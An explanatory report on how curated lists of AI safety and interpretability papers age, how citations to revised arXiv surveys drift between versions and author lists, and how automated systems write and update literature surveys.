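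A list that goes months without a change may still be maintained, as *awesome-llm-interpretability* shows. According to Ecosyste.ms, the list's last change was three months old on 30 October 2024. Ecosyste.ms had recorded a new one by the middle of 2025, but in January 2026 the last commit was six months old. Context Awesome's copy of the list from October 2026 has 97 resources, including tools that were missing in 2024. The 2024 README had 90, so the list grew by about seven entries in two years, and a reader who relied on it would have missed nearly everything published in that time.

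*awesome-mechanistic-interpretability-lm-papers* launched in June 2024 with a note that it was "Still under construction", and its maintainers finished a first round of collecting papers that July. SourcePulse's summary of the list still included the note in October 2026. Readers who see it reasonably expect more papers soon.

### *Awesome-LM-SSP*: about 80 papers a month

The growth of CryptoAILab's *Awesome-LM-SSP* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2024) is easy to measure, because several sites have copied its front page, which gives the number of papers in each category. The page's news items help to date the copies. The earliest copy, made between 13 May and 12 June 2024, lists 831 papers. The next has the news item from 17 August 2024 but not the one from 9 January 2025, so it was made between those dates. The list had 2,352 papers when Ecosyste.ms copied it in about January 2026.

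| Date of copy | Safety | Security | Privacy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May or June 2024 | 493 | 134 | 204 | 831 |
| August 2024 to January 2025 | 670 | 181 | 340 | 1,191 |
| About January 2026 | 1,183 | 457 | 712 | 2,352 |

The list gained 1,521 papers in 19 or 20 months, or 76 to 80 a month. It had grown at least twice as fast in the four or five months after its release, which fits a team working through a backlog. The date of the middle copy is too uncertain to tell whether the pace changed after those first months. The rate up to that copy could have been anywhere from about 45 to 165 papers a month.

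Over a year and a half, the list grew unevenly across topics. Papers on jailbreaks rose from 167 to 530 and papers on prompt injection from 14 to 114. The organisers also opened a category for agents, which soon had 132 papers. But the category for hallucination, when a model states false things as fact, grew only from 102 papers to 116. Researchers surely published more than 14 papers on hallucination in that time. A list can therefore be updated often and still be out of date on some topics, so the date of its last commit is a poor guide to its coverage of any one topic.

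Two other details make *Awesome-LM-SSP* look less current than it is. Its latest news item, from January 2025, marks the list's first anniversary, although CryptoAILab was still changing the list in February 2026. SourcePulse's summary from the same month gives a total of about 1,600 papers, some 750 fewer than Ecosyste.ms had found a few weeks earlier. SourcePulse had probably updated the star count and commit date without rewriting its summary, since the organisers are unlikely to have deleted a third of the list.

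### *Awesome-LLM-Safety*: "constantly updated"

The newest news item on *Awesome-LLM-Safety* and the newest paper on its front page are both from May 2024. Ecosyste.ms gives the last change as 24 January 2025, but it last checked the list on 31 January 2025, so its record doesn't show whether ydyjya made changes after that.

SourcePulse's page for the list by ydyjya is more recent. It shows a commit four days old and 1,508 stars, up from 1,137 at the end of January 2025. The page is undated, but it shows a gain of 165 stars in the previous 90 days. At that rate, the extra 371 stars would have taken about 200 days, which dates the page to roughly August 2025. The page also gives the list's age as one year, so it can't be later than October 2025, when the list turned two.

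ydyjya was therefore still changing the list at least several months after the date on Ecosyste.ms. The old front page is partly deliberate, because ydyjya reserves it for classic papers and promises to add the latest work to separate files by topic. To test the promise of constant updates, a reader would have to open the history of those files.

In June 2026 Context Awesome counted 1,900 stars for the list, and the newest paper it found on the front page was still the one from May 2024. Most entries there put the year first, so "23.07" means July 2023, but two web pages about jailbreaks are dated "12.10", which would mean October 2012, a decade before ChatGPT. Whoever added them probably meant 10 December.

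### Automatic lists

A script can keep adding papers to a list after its maintainer tires of doing so by hand. The website *Mechanistic Interpretability Hub*, for example, fetches interpretability papers every day from arXiv, the search engine Semantic Scholar and research laboratories' blogs. A recent update to a site like this is weak evidence that a person is checking the results.

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, maintained the best-known list of adversarial-example papers and tried to include every such paper on arXiv. The list had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A laboratory at the university has continued it automatically, using a classifier trained on Carlini's entries to learn which words distinguish papers on adversarial examples from other papers. The classifier scores each new arXiv paper from 0 to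 100%, and the list shows those that score at least 40%.

In a test on papers it hadn't trained on, the classifier had an AUC of 0.998, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen relevant paper above a randomly chosen irrelevant one 99.8% of the time. Irrelevant papers still get through because arXiv has so many of them. If the classifier wrongly accepted one in a thousand of the roughly 40,000 papers arXiv received in a month, it would add 40 irrelevant papers to the list. The threshold also lets in doubtful papers. If the scores are accurate probabilities, six in ten papers that score 40% don't belong on the list.

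Waseda University listed 226 papers for August 2026. One, with a score of 71%, tests how well programs detect machine-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. Another, with a score of 73%, is about filtering malicious database commands on websites. Neither title suggests a paper on adversarial examples. The score measures how closely a paper resembles those in a collection that ended in 2025, so a paper on a new kind of attack could score lower than a routine one.

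Even with some mistakes removed, that month's total is more than twice the average monthly growth of *Awesome-LM-SSP*, which covers a much wider subject. The comparison isn't exact because the dates differ, but five organisers collecting papers by hand must be missing some.

Peter Lorenz keeps a similar list but also checks it himself. He explains in *Adversrial Examples (Related Work)* that new papers appear automatically with a probability score, and that he usually goes through them twice a week to remove the irrelevant ones. He doesn't screen for quality, so any paper mainly about adversarial examples is included, and he sends readers who want recommendations to a reading list by Carlini.

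Carlini (2018) chose the papers in the reading list by hand for people new to the field. The reading list was last updated on 26 November 2019, when the complete list had just over 1,000 papers. The complete list has since grown more than tenfold.

People may still choose the papers in a list described as updating daily. The *Awesome Trustworthy Deep Learning Paper List* is labelled "Daily updating from ArXiv", but somebody evidently chose the papers on its front page, which has only a few per topic from the previous year, each with keywords and a short digest. A few digests begin with "The abstract discusses", so whoever wrote them, possibly a language model, probably worked from the abstract alone.

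The description of *awesome-trustworthy-deep-learning* has since become vaguer about updates. The Ecosyste.ms listing has the older wording, "Daily updating", while the Context Awesome listing from June 2026 has "Continually updating", which is easier to meet and harder to check.

### How single entries age

An entry can go out of date even while the list grows, probably most often because a preprint is later published at a peer-reviewed venue. In January 2025, the front page of *Awesome-LLM-Safety* listed arXiv as the venue for five papers from 2023. A reader can't tell from the list whether any of them had since passed peer review. CryptoAILab's shared spreadsheet is an easy way to catch such changes, though it depends on people reporting them.

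A published paper may also appear on a list twice. *awesome-llm-interpretability* has two entries for *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, one linking to arXiv and the other to OpenReview, a site that conferences use for peer review. The entries have different descriptions, so a reader might think they are different papers.

Changed titles cause a similar problem. Ma and colleagues changed the title of *Safety at Scale*, so a reader who searches an old list for the new title won't find the survey, and a maintainer who checks for duplicates by title could add it again.

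Withdrawal matters more. If authors withdraw a paper because of an error, its entry on a list looks the same, and readers who don't follow the link will still think the paper is valid.

Dead links are the easiest fault to find because a program can test every address, but this test won't catch a working link to the wrong paper. In the 2024 copy of *awesome-llm-interpretability*, four different titles link to the same arXiv paper, so at least three of the links are wrong. Some descriptions are also off by one entry. An article about how a small model completes Python documentation has the description of a paper on scaling laws, and the entry below it has the article's description. The article still had the wrong description in October 2026, after at least one more commit.

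### Should anyone remove a dead list?

Sorhus's awesome project links to hundreds of lists and has had to decide what to do when maintainers abandon them. In *No longer actively maintained repositories*, a GitHub discussion from around 2017, the user chaconnewu listed every repository in the project that had not changed in the previous three months. The post was meant as a starting point for removing abandoned lists, but people soon disagreed about what it showed.

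One objection was that a small community may not produce much to add. davisonio picked out the lists in the results that had unreviewed pull requests, arguing that neglected contributions were the real problem. The maintainer of a list about Cordova, a tool for building phone apps, replied that only one request had been waiting, then dealt with it. Somebody else suggested changing the test to whether a maintainer had gone three months without reviewing a pull request.

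That test had faults too. A maintainer could pass it by answering requests while leaving obsolete entries in place. The list for Django, a web framework, looked abandoned on GitHub but was still maintained on another site. Counting pull requests would also miss most suggestions to safety lists that accept them through issues.

Sorhus doubted that a program could define inactivity. He wrote that some lists were quiet because their subject was obscure and others because they were "pretty much done". JesseTG proposed asking maintainers to check in every six months, and another user wanted to use automatic measures only to flag lists for a person to examine. The discussion never settled on a rule. People wanted one test to show whether the maintainer was reachable, whether contributions were considered fairly and whether the entries were still good, but a list can meet some of these criteria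 without meeting them all.

Waiting also lets proposed changes pile up. In 2020 a contributor to the list for GraphQL, a language for requesting data, reported that the list had 112 open pull requests, up from 79 in an earlier comment. The contributor had emailed the maintainer in January and received no reply. Other people were willing to help, but the maintainer hadn't given anyone else permission to accept changes.

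Sorhus's objection is weaker for a list of papers on language-model safety, because the subject is neither obscure nor nearly finished. Six months without a new paper would be good grounds for a warning on the front page, but not for removal, since *awesome-llm-interpretability* resumed updates after a similar gap. Maintainers can also give the warning themselves, as in the README of *awesome adversarial machine learning*, which has a notice that the list is no longer updated with recent papers.

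## Which version a citation points to

A citation to a survey usually gives the authors, a year and an arXiv number. If the authors have since revised the survey, the year may refer to a different version from the one the arXiv number links to.

Andernach (1998), in *Library & Information Services*, traced this "version problem" to the days when preprints existed only on paper. Astronomers relied on preprints for the latest research and quoted them before the papers were published. They were unlikely to notice later changes, and the passage they had quoted might be different in the published paper or missing from it.

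### Four ways to cite a revised survey

An author can cite a survey by its base arXiv identifier, the identifier of a specific version, the DOI that arXiv assigns, or the DOI of the journal edition.

| Form | Example | What it opens a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Base identifier | arXiv:YYMM.NNNNN | The newest version, or a notice if the authors have withdrawn the survey |
| Versioned identifier | arXiv:YYMM.NNNNNv2 | Version 2 |
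| arXiv DOI | 10.48550/arXiv.YYMM.NNNNN | The same page as the base identifier |
| Journal DOI | Varies by publisher | The journal edition, sometimes behind a paywall |

Suppose a researcher cited *AI Alignment*, by Ji and colleagues, in March 2025, when v5 was the newest version. A year later, the base identifier would have opened v6, while the identifier ending in "v5" would have opened the text the researcher had read. arXiv would have shown on the v5 page that a newer version existed.

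Each paper has one arXiv DOI, which always leads to the newest version. This DOI is the easiest of the four to misunderstand, because a DOI is supposed to be permanent and people may assume the text is too. When authors post a replacement, arXiv keeps the DOI and updates the details registered with it. A program that looks up the same DOI in 2023 and 2026 can therefore get two different lists of authors.

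Like arXiv, the main preprint servers for biology and medicine, bioRxiv and medRxiv, use one DOI for all versions of a preprint (openRxiv, *Understanding DOIs for preprints*, 2025). openRxiv, which runs both servers, acknowledges that opinions differ on whether each version should have its own DOI. Zenodo, an archive for data and software, gives each version a DOI and adds another for the work as a whole.

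An author can't point to an older version by adding ".v2" to a DOI. According to Zenodo's help page *What is DOI versioning?*, the DOI system doesn't recognise such endings, whoever issued the DOI. On arXiv, only the versioned identifier leads to a particular version.

### The year in arXiv's ready-made entry

Most computer scientists use BibTeX, a format that stores the details of each source so that a program can build the bibliography. arXiv offers a ready-made BibTeX entry for every paper, and the year in that entry is the year of the newest version.

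*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The paper's arXiv-style entry gives the year as 2023, so a reader relying on that date would wrongly conclude that the transformer came after ChatGPT.

Vaswani and seven co-authors posted the first version of "Attention Is All You Need" on 12 June 2017, the fifth that December, and two more in the summer of 2023. The last four versions have the same file size to the nearest kilobyte, so the 2023 revisions were probably small, but they changed the year in the citation entry from 2017 to 2023.

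arXiv hasn't always done it this way. An older entry for a paper first posted in 2015 and revised in 2017 gave the year as 2015, while Zotero, a program for managing references, gave 2017. The two rules suit different needs. A first-version date shows when an idea appeared, but it is misleading on a text that discusses research from two years later.

The ready-made entry also leaves out the version number, which arXiv's guidance on references recommends including. This is the more serious fault, because a reader who knows the version can look up its date, but the year alone doesn't identify the version. *AI Alignment*, for example, had three versions in 2024.

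Some outside tools include the version number in a citation. A small program on PyPI, a site that distributes Python software, takes an arXiv identifier without a version number and returns an entry with one. Two researchers who read the same survey on the same day can therefore cite it differently without choosing to, because their tools differ. The entry can also change once authors add a journal's DOI to the arXiv record, because arXiv then appears to take the details from Crossref, the publishers' registry. Someone who has read only the arXiv text may then cite the journal.

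In November 2025, users reported in *API Response has incorrect "updated" date* that one of the services programs use to collect arXiv's data was giving the wrong date for papers' latest updates. arXiv confirmed that the service was giving the date of the last change to a paper's record, probably an added journal reference, instead of the date of its newest version. A survey could therefore appear to have been updated on a day when its text had not changed.

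arXiv also supplies its records in several formats, which don't agree. According to a complaint in *created timestamp in OAI-PMH*, one format gives the dates of the first and latest versions. Another gives the latest version's date as the date of creation, along with an unexplained date two days later. A database that relies on the second format will make an old survey look new.

### One survey, several years and author lists

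If arXiv always took the year in its ready-made citation entry from the newest version, the year in the entry for the survey *AI Alignment* depended on when someone copied it.

| When the entry was copied | Newest version | Year in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 to 1 January 2024 | v1 or v2 | 2023 |
| 2 January 2024 to 3 April 2025 | v3, v4 or v5 | 2024 |
| From 4 April 2025 | v6 | 2025 |

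The journal edition adds a fourth possible citation year, 2026. None of these years is wrong, but a reader who finds "Ji et al., 2023" in one bibliography and "Ji et al., 2025" in another could reasonably think they were two different surveys.

The author lists don't match either, even among pages that give the same year.

| Where the details appear | Year | Authors | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
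| First page of v1 | 2023 | 25 | Includes Yingshan Lei |
| Web page of Hantao Lou, a co-author | 2023 | 24 | Without Lei |
| Bavarian library catalogue | 2024 | 25 | Includes Lei |
| *Awesome LLM Papers*, a curated list | 2023 | 26 | Without Lei, with Lukas Vierling and Donghai Hong |

The *Awesome LLM Papers* entry for the survey by Ji and colleagues combines a year and an author list that no single version had. It gives the year of v1, but its 26 authors include Vierling and Hong, who weren't on the record that the Bavarian catalogue copied in May 2024, when v5 came out. The only later version is v6, from April 2025, so the author list almost certainly comes from that version.

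The choice of version matters most to people whose names appear in only some versions. Lei loses credit when someone cites the newest author list, and Vierling and Hong lose it when someone copies an entry from 2023. In-text citations to "Ji et al." hide the difference, but databases attribute the work using the full author list.

### When the cited passage is no longer there

A wrong year is a nuisance. It's worse when a reader opens a survey to check a quotation and can't find it.

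In the abstract of v1, Ji and colleagues wrote that alignment aims to "build AI systems that are in accordance with human intentions and ...". By May 2024, according to the library's copy, they had changed this to "make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values".

The two definitions are close, and the second was already in the introduction of v1, so the team may only have wanted to use the same sentence in both places. But the difference could matter to a philosopher. A system that behaves well because it is being watched might meet the second definition but not the first. If the philosopher quoted the 2023 abstract and cited only the base identifier, readers who looked it up would find the later wording and might suspect a misquotation.

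The v1 abstract of *AI Alignment* gave "the lack of an up-to-date systematic survey" as the reason for writing one. The later abstract also drops this claim, and describes the survey as an up-to-date overview. A researcher who cited the paper as evidence that the field had no good survey in 2023 would now send readers to an abstract that doesn't support the point. Anyone who quoted the labels "outer" and "inner" alignment, which the survey removed from its scheme after two days, has the same problem.

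Counts can also change between versions. A sentence such as "a 2025 survey found 390 papers on the safety of large models" was accurate for the first version of *Safety at Scale*, but the base identifier now opens a version with a total of 706. A reader who doesn't check the older versions will think the writer got it wrong.

Reference managers can add to the confusion by combining details from different versions of a paper. In a discussion titled *Zotero 7*, a user described importing a physics paper and getting the PDF of v2, the address of the newest version, v3, and the publication details of the journal article. A researcher who later quotes that PDF will cite the journal without knowing that the published text may be different.

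### What studies of citing practice show

There seems to be no published count of how many references to arXiv papers, including surveys, specify a version. Existing studies cover related questions.

Ferrer-Sapena, Peset and colleagues (2018) tried to trace citations of arXiv papers in journals indexed by Web of Science, a large commercial database, up to December 2015. They found no fixed rules for citing preprints. Some references contained little more than a surname, a year and the word "arXiv". If two or more preprints matched a reference, the team classified it as untraceable. They identified 554 papers. Most researchers now copy references from software, which has probably made such incomplete references rarer, but the software also leaves out the version.

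Some people also keep citing a preprint after the journal version comes out. In a 2018 post on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, Phil Davis looked at citations to a biology paper that appeared on bioRxiv in February 2014 and in a journal in January 2015. Web of Science had 27 references to the preprint and 2,304 to the journal article. Sixteen of the 27 dated from 2015 or later. Davis suggested that researchers were citing copies they had downloaded early or reusing old references.

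One paper can't establish a rate, and a share of about 1% is small. The problem is probably worse for surveys in AI safety, because their journal editions can take much longer to appear. The biology paper took 11 months to reach print, while *AI Alignment* took two and a half years. By then, many of its readers must have already saved a reference to the arXiv version.

A researcher who wants to cite the published edition may not know it exists. Bloch, Rückert and Friedrich (2023), in *PreprintResolver*, examined the records of 393,434 computer science papers on arXiv and found that 78% had neither a journal reference nor a publisher's DOI. They searched four databases for published editions of a random sample of 1,000 such papers, all first submitted before 2022, and found one for 603 of them.

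Of the computer science papers submitted to arXiv before 2022, 76% had no publication details. If the sample is typical, about 46% of all the papers had a published version that the arXiv record didn't formally mention. The matches seem reliable, since all 100 that the team checked by hand had at least one plausible result, although three also had a wrong or untraceable one.

The comments field is the easiest clue to a published version, and it listed the journal or conference for 46 of those 100 papers. Only 186 of the 1,000 papers appeared in all four databases, so a student who checks just one can easily miss a published version.

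Bloch and colleagues warn that people may cite outdated versions that contain errors, but they didn't measure how often this happens. Their own reference list is a good model because it gives a version number for each of its four arXiv papers. But a team that built a tool for better citations is unlikely to be typical, so its list doesn't show how other researchers cite.

For most research papers, citing the wrong version may do little harm. *A study of referencing changes in preprint-publication pairs across multiple fields* (Akbaritabar, Stephen and Squazzoni, 2021) compared the reference lists of 6,024 preprints with those of the published articles. It found that 90% of references were unchanged and 8% were new, leaving about 2% that authors dropped or altered.

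Two editions of a survey can be very different, despite the reassuring average from Akbaritabar and colleagues. More than 70% of the references in the arXiv version of *AI Alignment* are missing from the list for its journal edition. A researcher who finds a paper through the longer arXiv version but cites the shorter journal edition may send readers to a text that never mentions that paper.

### How databases merge and split versions

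Google Scholar groups the copies of a paper it finds on the web and adds up their citations. As a reader pointed out in a comment at The Scholarly Kitchen, this keeps authors' credit from being split between a preprint and an article. But the total doesn't show which version people used. If a survey has 1,000 citations, some of the citing researchers may have read a version with 390 summaries and others a version with 706.

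In Davis's example, Web of Science listed the preprint and the journal article separately. It also listed the preprint under different sources, because some citing authors gave the source as "bioRxiv", others gave "preprint" and one gave none. Davis objected that references to a preprint don't count towards a journal's Impact Factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its articles, and that authors may struggle to add up their own citations.

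Ferrer-Sapena and colleagues compared citation counts from arXiv, journals' websites and Web of Science, and found that they were completely different. They thought this did limited harm to authors because journals in Web of Science cited few preprints at the time. That is less reassuring for people who write safety surveys, which may spend years on arXiv before a journal publishes them.

Databases can also merge records incorrectly. In December 2025, users of OpenAlex, a free database of research, discussed articles that seemed to cite work published after them. In *Older works referencing newer works*, one user traced a case to a Chinese preprint server, where people had apparently uploaded copies of somebody else's paper. The server registered each copy with its upload date as the publication date, and OpenAlex attached those records to the original. A well-known survey is likely to be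 copied this way, so an odd year in a database doesn't prove that the authors revised it.

### How to cite a GitHub list

A paper list has no version numbers, and its address always opens the current README. *Awesome-LM-SSP* had 831 papers in mid-2024 and 2,352 by about January 2026. A reference that gives only the address can't support either figure.

| What the citation includes | What a reader can recover |
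|---|---|
| Address only | The list as it is today |
| Address and access date | The list on that date, after a search through its history |
| Commit identifier | The exact text, as long as the repository and its history survive |
| DOI of an archived copy | The exact text, even if the maintainer deletes the repository |

A commit identifier is a long string of letters and digits that Git generates for each recorded change. GitHub can create a link that contains the identifier and opens the file as it stood after that change. Making the link takes a few seconds, so it is worth doing when citing a number or category from a list.

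An archived copy is safer but usually needs the maintainer's help. Zenodo can save a repository automatically whenever the maintainer publishes a release, but paper lists rarely have releases. *DOI versioning*, a guide from CERN, the physics laboratory that runs Zenodo, recommends citing the DOI of the specific version in most cases, so that readers can see exactly what the writer used. It recommends the DOI that covers all versions only when the writer means to cite the work as it changes.

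Maintainers can make this easier by adding a CITATION file, a small text file with the details they want people to cite. GitHub turns it into a reference on the repository's front page. Software authors often provide a similar reference. The one Ram and Broman (2026) supply for aRxiv, their program for retrieving arXiv records, includes the year, version number and GitHub address. A paper list has no version number, so its maintainer would have to use a date or a commit and keep it up to date.

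Nobody knows how often researchers use a list without citing it. It would be hard to find out, because a paper found through a list looks the same in a bibliography as one found any other way. Researchers' treatment of other repositories suggests that they often leave lists uncited. Bloch and colleagues mention four GitHub projects only in footnotes, with a URL and an access date, though their reference list includes research papers about three of them. The only repository listed there under its own name had a Zenodo DOI.

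The README for the *AI Alignment* companion list asks people to cite the survey, so credit for the list goes to a paper that different people may have written. This is harmless while the survey's authors maintain the list themselves, but if a student takes it over later, the student's work earns citations for the survey's authors.

### Choosing a version to cite

The exact version is the right one to cite for anything a reader might want to check, including quotations, definitions, counts and criticism. For criticism it is the only fair choice, since a later version may have fixed the fault. However, an old version can mislead a newcomer who opens it for general information, although arXiv shows when a newer one exists.

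The newest version suits a general recommendation such as "for an introduction to alignment, see Ji and colleagues". The recommendation doesn't rely on any particular claim in the survey, so a reader in 2028 is better off with the version that is newest then. There is a small risk that the authors will replace the long survey with a summary or withdraw it.

The journal version is the best one to cite when peer review matters, for instance in advice to a government. Davis also argues that citations are the basis of a reward system, which works badly when they go to a preprint server. In the comments on his post, a member of the bioRxiv team replied that a citation mainly acknowledges where a statement came from. He suggested that some researchers may cite a preprint on purpose because it contains something the article lacks.

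The reply is more convincing for surveys. If the journal edition omits 575 references, a researcher who used one of the missing passages has to cite the arXiv version. Other commenters raised the possibility that publishers might replace preprint citations with citations to the published articles. One objected that someone would have to confirm that both texts contain the cited point. A copy editor is unlikely to do that for a 216-page survey.

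Cost also limits which version people can cite. One commenter refused to cite an article that was too expensive to read, which is reasonable when the publisher's e-book of *Safety at Scale* costs $320. Citing an unread text because it looks more respectable is worse than citing a preprint.

A reference can give the year of the first version, the version used and its date, and the journal edition if there is one. For *AI Alignment*, that would be "2023; v6, April 2025". Anyone using arXiv's ready-made entry has to add the version by hand, preferably on the day they read the survey.

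## Machine-written surveys and proposals for surveys built to be updated

Version numbers help readers only when someone revises a survey instead of replacing it, and replacing one has become cheap. *SurveyWeave* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a survey of 15,000 to 22,000 words in just under two hours, at an average cost of about $28.

### Counting machine-written surveys

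Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, tried to measure the effect of such tools on arXiv. (This is a different Lin from the one who counted arXiv versions.) In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many computers send a website so many requests that real visitors can't get through. Lin and colleagues argue that machine-written surveys overwhelm researchers' attention in a similar way.

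They collected 10,063 computer science papers from 2020 to 2024 with a word such as "survey", "review" or "taxonomy" in the title. The number rose every year, and faster from about 2022. Searching by title word is good enough to show a trend, though it misses *Foundational Challenges*, whose full title contains none of the words, and includes papers about peer review. A bigger problem is that they didn't compare the count with the growth of computer science as a whole, so it doesn't show whether surveys became a larger share of all papers.

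The team then ran the surveys through a program that estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a text. The average score rose sharply after 2022. Two other detectors gave these yearly increases:

| Detector | 2020–2021 | 2021–2022 | 2022–2023 | 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeTeCtive | 23% | 11% | 31% | 42% |
| MAGE | 16% | 19% | 71% | 53% |

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, too late to affect many surveys from that year. But both detectors' scores had already risen by more than a third since 2020, so something else raised them, perhaps a change in topics or earlier writing tools. The faster rise afterwards is hard to explain without chatbots, but a detector can't reliably distinguish a survey that a model wrote from one that a person wrote in Chinese and a model translated. Lin and colleagues also give no error rate for surveys. They could have estimated one from their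 own collection, since almost any survey from 2020 with a high score is a false alarm.

They also counted "abnormal" authors, who posted more than three surveys in a month with fewer than two collaborators. It is hard to see how anyone could write that many by hand, though a few people may have been posting a backlog. The count suggests that some authors were mass-producing surveys, but it does not measure what share of all surveys they produced. arXiv's cap of two new papers a month has since made the pattern much harder to repeat.

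Lin and colleagues' most striking figure comes from their smallest sample, ten recent surveys on one machine learning topic, in which any two shared 60–70% of their references on average. They report less than 40% for surveys on similar topics before 2022, and less than 1% for two surveys picked at random. The random baseline is of little use because surveys of unrelated subjects, such as jailbreaks and computer graphics, would be expected to cite different papers. The older surveys are a better comparison, but the higher overlap could also arise because a new subject has few papers to cite, or because authors borrow references from earlier surveys, as they always have. A fair test would compare surveys of one subject from the same months, including some known to be written by people. Lin and colleagues themselves say that the overlap isn't definitive proof of machine writing.

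A search for phrases such as "as an AI language model" found several surveys that nobody had edited properly. In most subjects, such a phrase is close to proof that a survey contains unedited machine-written text. It is weaker evidence in surveys of chatbot safety, which may quote the phrase as an example of a model refusing a request.

### How a system writes a survey

*AutoSurvey*, from 2024, set the pattern that most later systems followed. *SurveyBench* (2025) describes the common stages as retrieval, outlining and drafting, and Zhang and colleagues give details of how AutoSurvey carries them out:

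1. **Retrieve.** The system converts the topic and every abstract in its database into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It picks the 1,500 papers whose numbers are closest to the topic's.
2. **Outline.** That is too much text to handle well at once, so the language model takes the papers in batches, drafts an outline from each batch and merges the outlines.
3. **Draft.** The system retrieves 60 papers for each subsection, and the model writes the subsections in parallel from the abstracts.
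4. **Attach citations.** The model puts paper titles in brackets as it writes. A program links each one to the nearest title in the database, and the model then checks the citations.

SurveyForge, from 2025, improved the second step by giving the model outlines from an index of 12,756 surveys by people.

Each step can introduce errors that later steps don't fix. A paper missed in retrieval won't be added later, and abstracts rarely mention a study's weaknesses. Linking to the nearest title is especially risky, because a partly wrong title will still match something. When Zhang and colleagues ran AutoSurvey, it treated mathematical notation in brackets as paper titles, and they had to restore the notation.

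SurveyWeave, their own system, can revise its earlier decisions. It has separate agents for the papers, the outline and the text.

The paper agent begins with a broad search. A language model labels about 500 of the results as relevant or not, and a simple statistical model learns from those labels to rank the rest. The language model then works down the ranking in batches of 100 and stops after two batches in a row with fewer than 4% relevant papers. For background reading, the agent follows the references of the *n* papers it has kept and adds up to 16√*n* more, so it can add 320 background papers if it has kept 400, and 640 if it has kept 1,600.

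The outline agent drafts several outlines, each organised on a different principle, and chooses one. The text agent writes a short trial draft to find overlapping sections, then writes the full survey. The agents review the result for up to three rounds. If a section lacks evidence, the text agent can request more papers or a different outline. Removing these exchanges lowered the overall score from 88.5 to 84.0 out of 100 in a comparison of four variants.

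### How accurate the citations are

Zhang and colleagues tested their system on 36 topics, including prompt injection. They reran the older systems with the same writing model, GPT-6.1 Sol, so differences in the results come mainly from the systems' designs. They also asked Codex, a general-purpose coding agent, to search the web and write a survey.

| System | Claims that the cited papers support | Needed citations present | Citations relevant | Cost per survey |
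|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 85.8% | 64.4% | 96.5% | $1.05 |
| AutoSurvey | 93.6% | 84.0% | 98.5% | $4.39 |
| SurveyForge | 93.1% | 82.2% | 98.4% | $7.60 |
| SurveyAgent-HKA | 98.7% | 96.6% | 99.1% | $7.72 |
| SurveyWeave | 97.6% | 96.6% | 98.9% | $27.82 |

For the first column, a language model sampled 120 factual claims from each survey and compared them with the full text of the papers cited. Partially supported claims scored zero. By this measure, about 2.4% of the claims in SurveyWeave's surveys lacked full support, compared with 14.2% in Codex's. SurveyAgent-HKA did slightly better than SurveyWeave for about a quarter of the price, though it explained less of each subject.

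These are good results, but the judge wasn't independent. GPT-6 Luna checked the claims, and it had also written summaries of papers that SurveyWeave used. The team excluded claims whose sources were unobtainable. It also didn't run the same test on surveys written by people, so the table doesn't show whether SurveyWeave misreports papers more or less often than they do.

A different test gave much lower figures. In *DeepSurvey*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that citations supported 44% of AutoSurvey's claims and 50% of SurveyForge's, and that only 34% and 42% of the two systems' citations were relevant. Their own system reached 63% for support and 57% for relevance. They used another model, MiMo-V2.5, both to write the surveys and to judge them, so the lower scores could reflect worse writing, stricter judging or both. The two tests also differed on which of the older systems was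 better at supporting its claims.

Readers seem fairly satisfied with machine-written surveys. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, experts preferred DeepSurvey's surveys to human-written ones 83.3% of the time. *SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026) reports a study with 83 responses to ten generated surveys, and concludes that they are useful starting points but still need experts for critical analysis. Readers may prefer a survey without having opened the papers it cites, so their preference doesn't show that it is accurate.

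### Updating an existing survey

None of these tests covers revising an existing survey. Zhang and colleagues mention keeping a survey up to date as a possible extension of SurveyWeave, but they haven't tried it. The system in *Deep Academic Survey* (2026) adds new papers to its database as they appear, so the next survey is more current, but it doesn't update the previous one.

Generating a new survey every month with SurveyWeave would cost only about $334 a year, but each survey could have different categories, wording and mistakes. Corrections people had made to the previous survey would disappear, along with passages other papers had quoted.

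In *Toward Living Narrative Reviews*, Fok, Siu and Weld (2025) interviewed 11 authors of computing surveys about revising their work. The interviewees described three kinds of update. Empirical updates add results and recalculate totals, structural updates alter the categories, and interpretative updates reconsider what the evidence means and which problems remain open. One new paper may require changes to a table, a chart, several totals and a conclusion, so one interviewee planned to revise in bulk.

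The participating authors were happy to leave routine counting to AI but doubted that it could do the interpretation. They also said that universities gave them little credit for updates. Only 11 of the 128 people invited took part. They were describing AI as it was before 2025, so their doubts about it have probably aged less well than their account of the work itself.

*Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of conversations with language models, documents its update unusually clearly. Its first version covered 275 studies. Over the following year, the authors gathered 222 more candidates and included 128, for a total of 403. Two searches with AI research tools supplied 68 of the candidates, almost a third, and databases of papers and conferences supplied 110. People applied the same inclusion rules as before. The authors reconstructed the counts by source afterwards, and they don't say how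 many of the AI's suggestions they included.

*Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (Martin and Van Durme, 2026) is the most direct test of automatic updating, using short research reports and Wikipedia articles. In this method, modeled on GitHub pull requests, a language model breaks new sources into single claims and compares each with the existing document. It drops claims that the document already covers, assigns new ones to a section and flags contradictions. It then rewrites only the sections that need additions, and a reviewer can see both the list of claims and the changes to the text.

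For the reports, they compared this method with writing a new report and with giving the model the new sources directly. The two middle columns below come from a test in which half the documents arrived later.

| Method | Old text kept | New facts included | Claims that sources support | Length compared with old report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a new report | 37.3% | 22% | 88% | 1.2 times |
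| Revise from full sources | 98.2% | 63% | 62% | 4.3 times |
| Revise from separate claims | 96.3% | 68% | 73% | 4.7 times |

Revising from claims preserved nearly all the old text and included three times as many new facts as starting from scratch. But the revised reports grew almost fivefold, which makes it much easier to include everything, and they were less accurate than the reports written from scratch. A survey that grew at this rate would be unreadable after two updates. The experiment used a fairly small model, and a stronger one might be more accurate.

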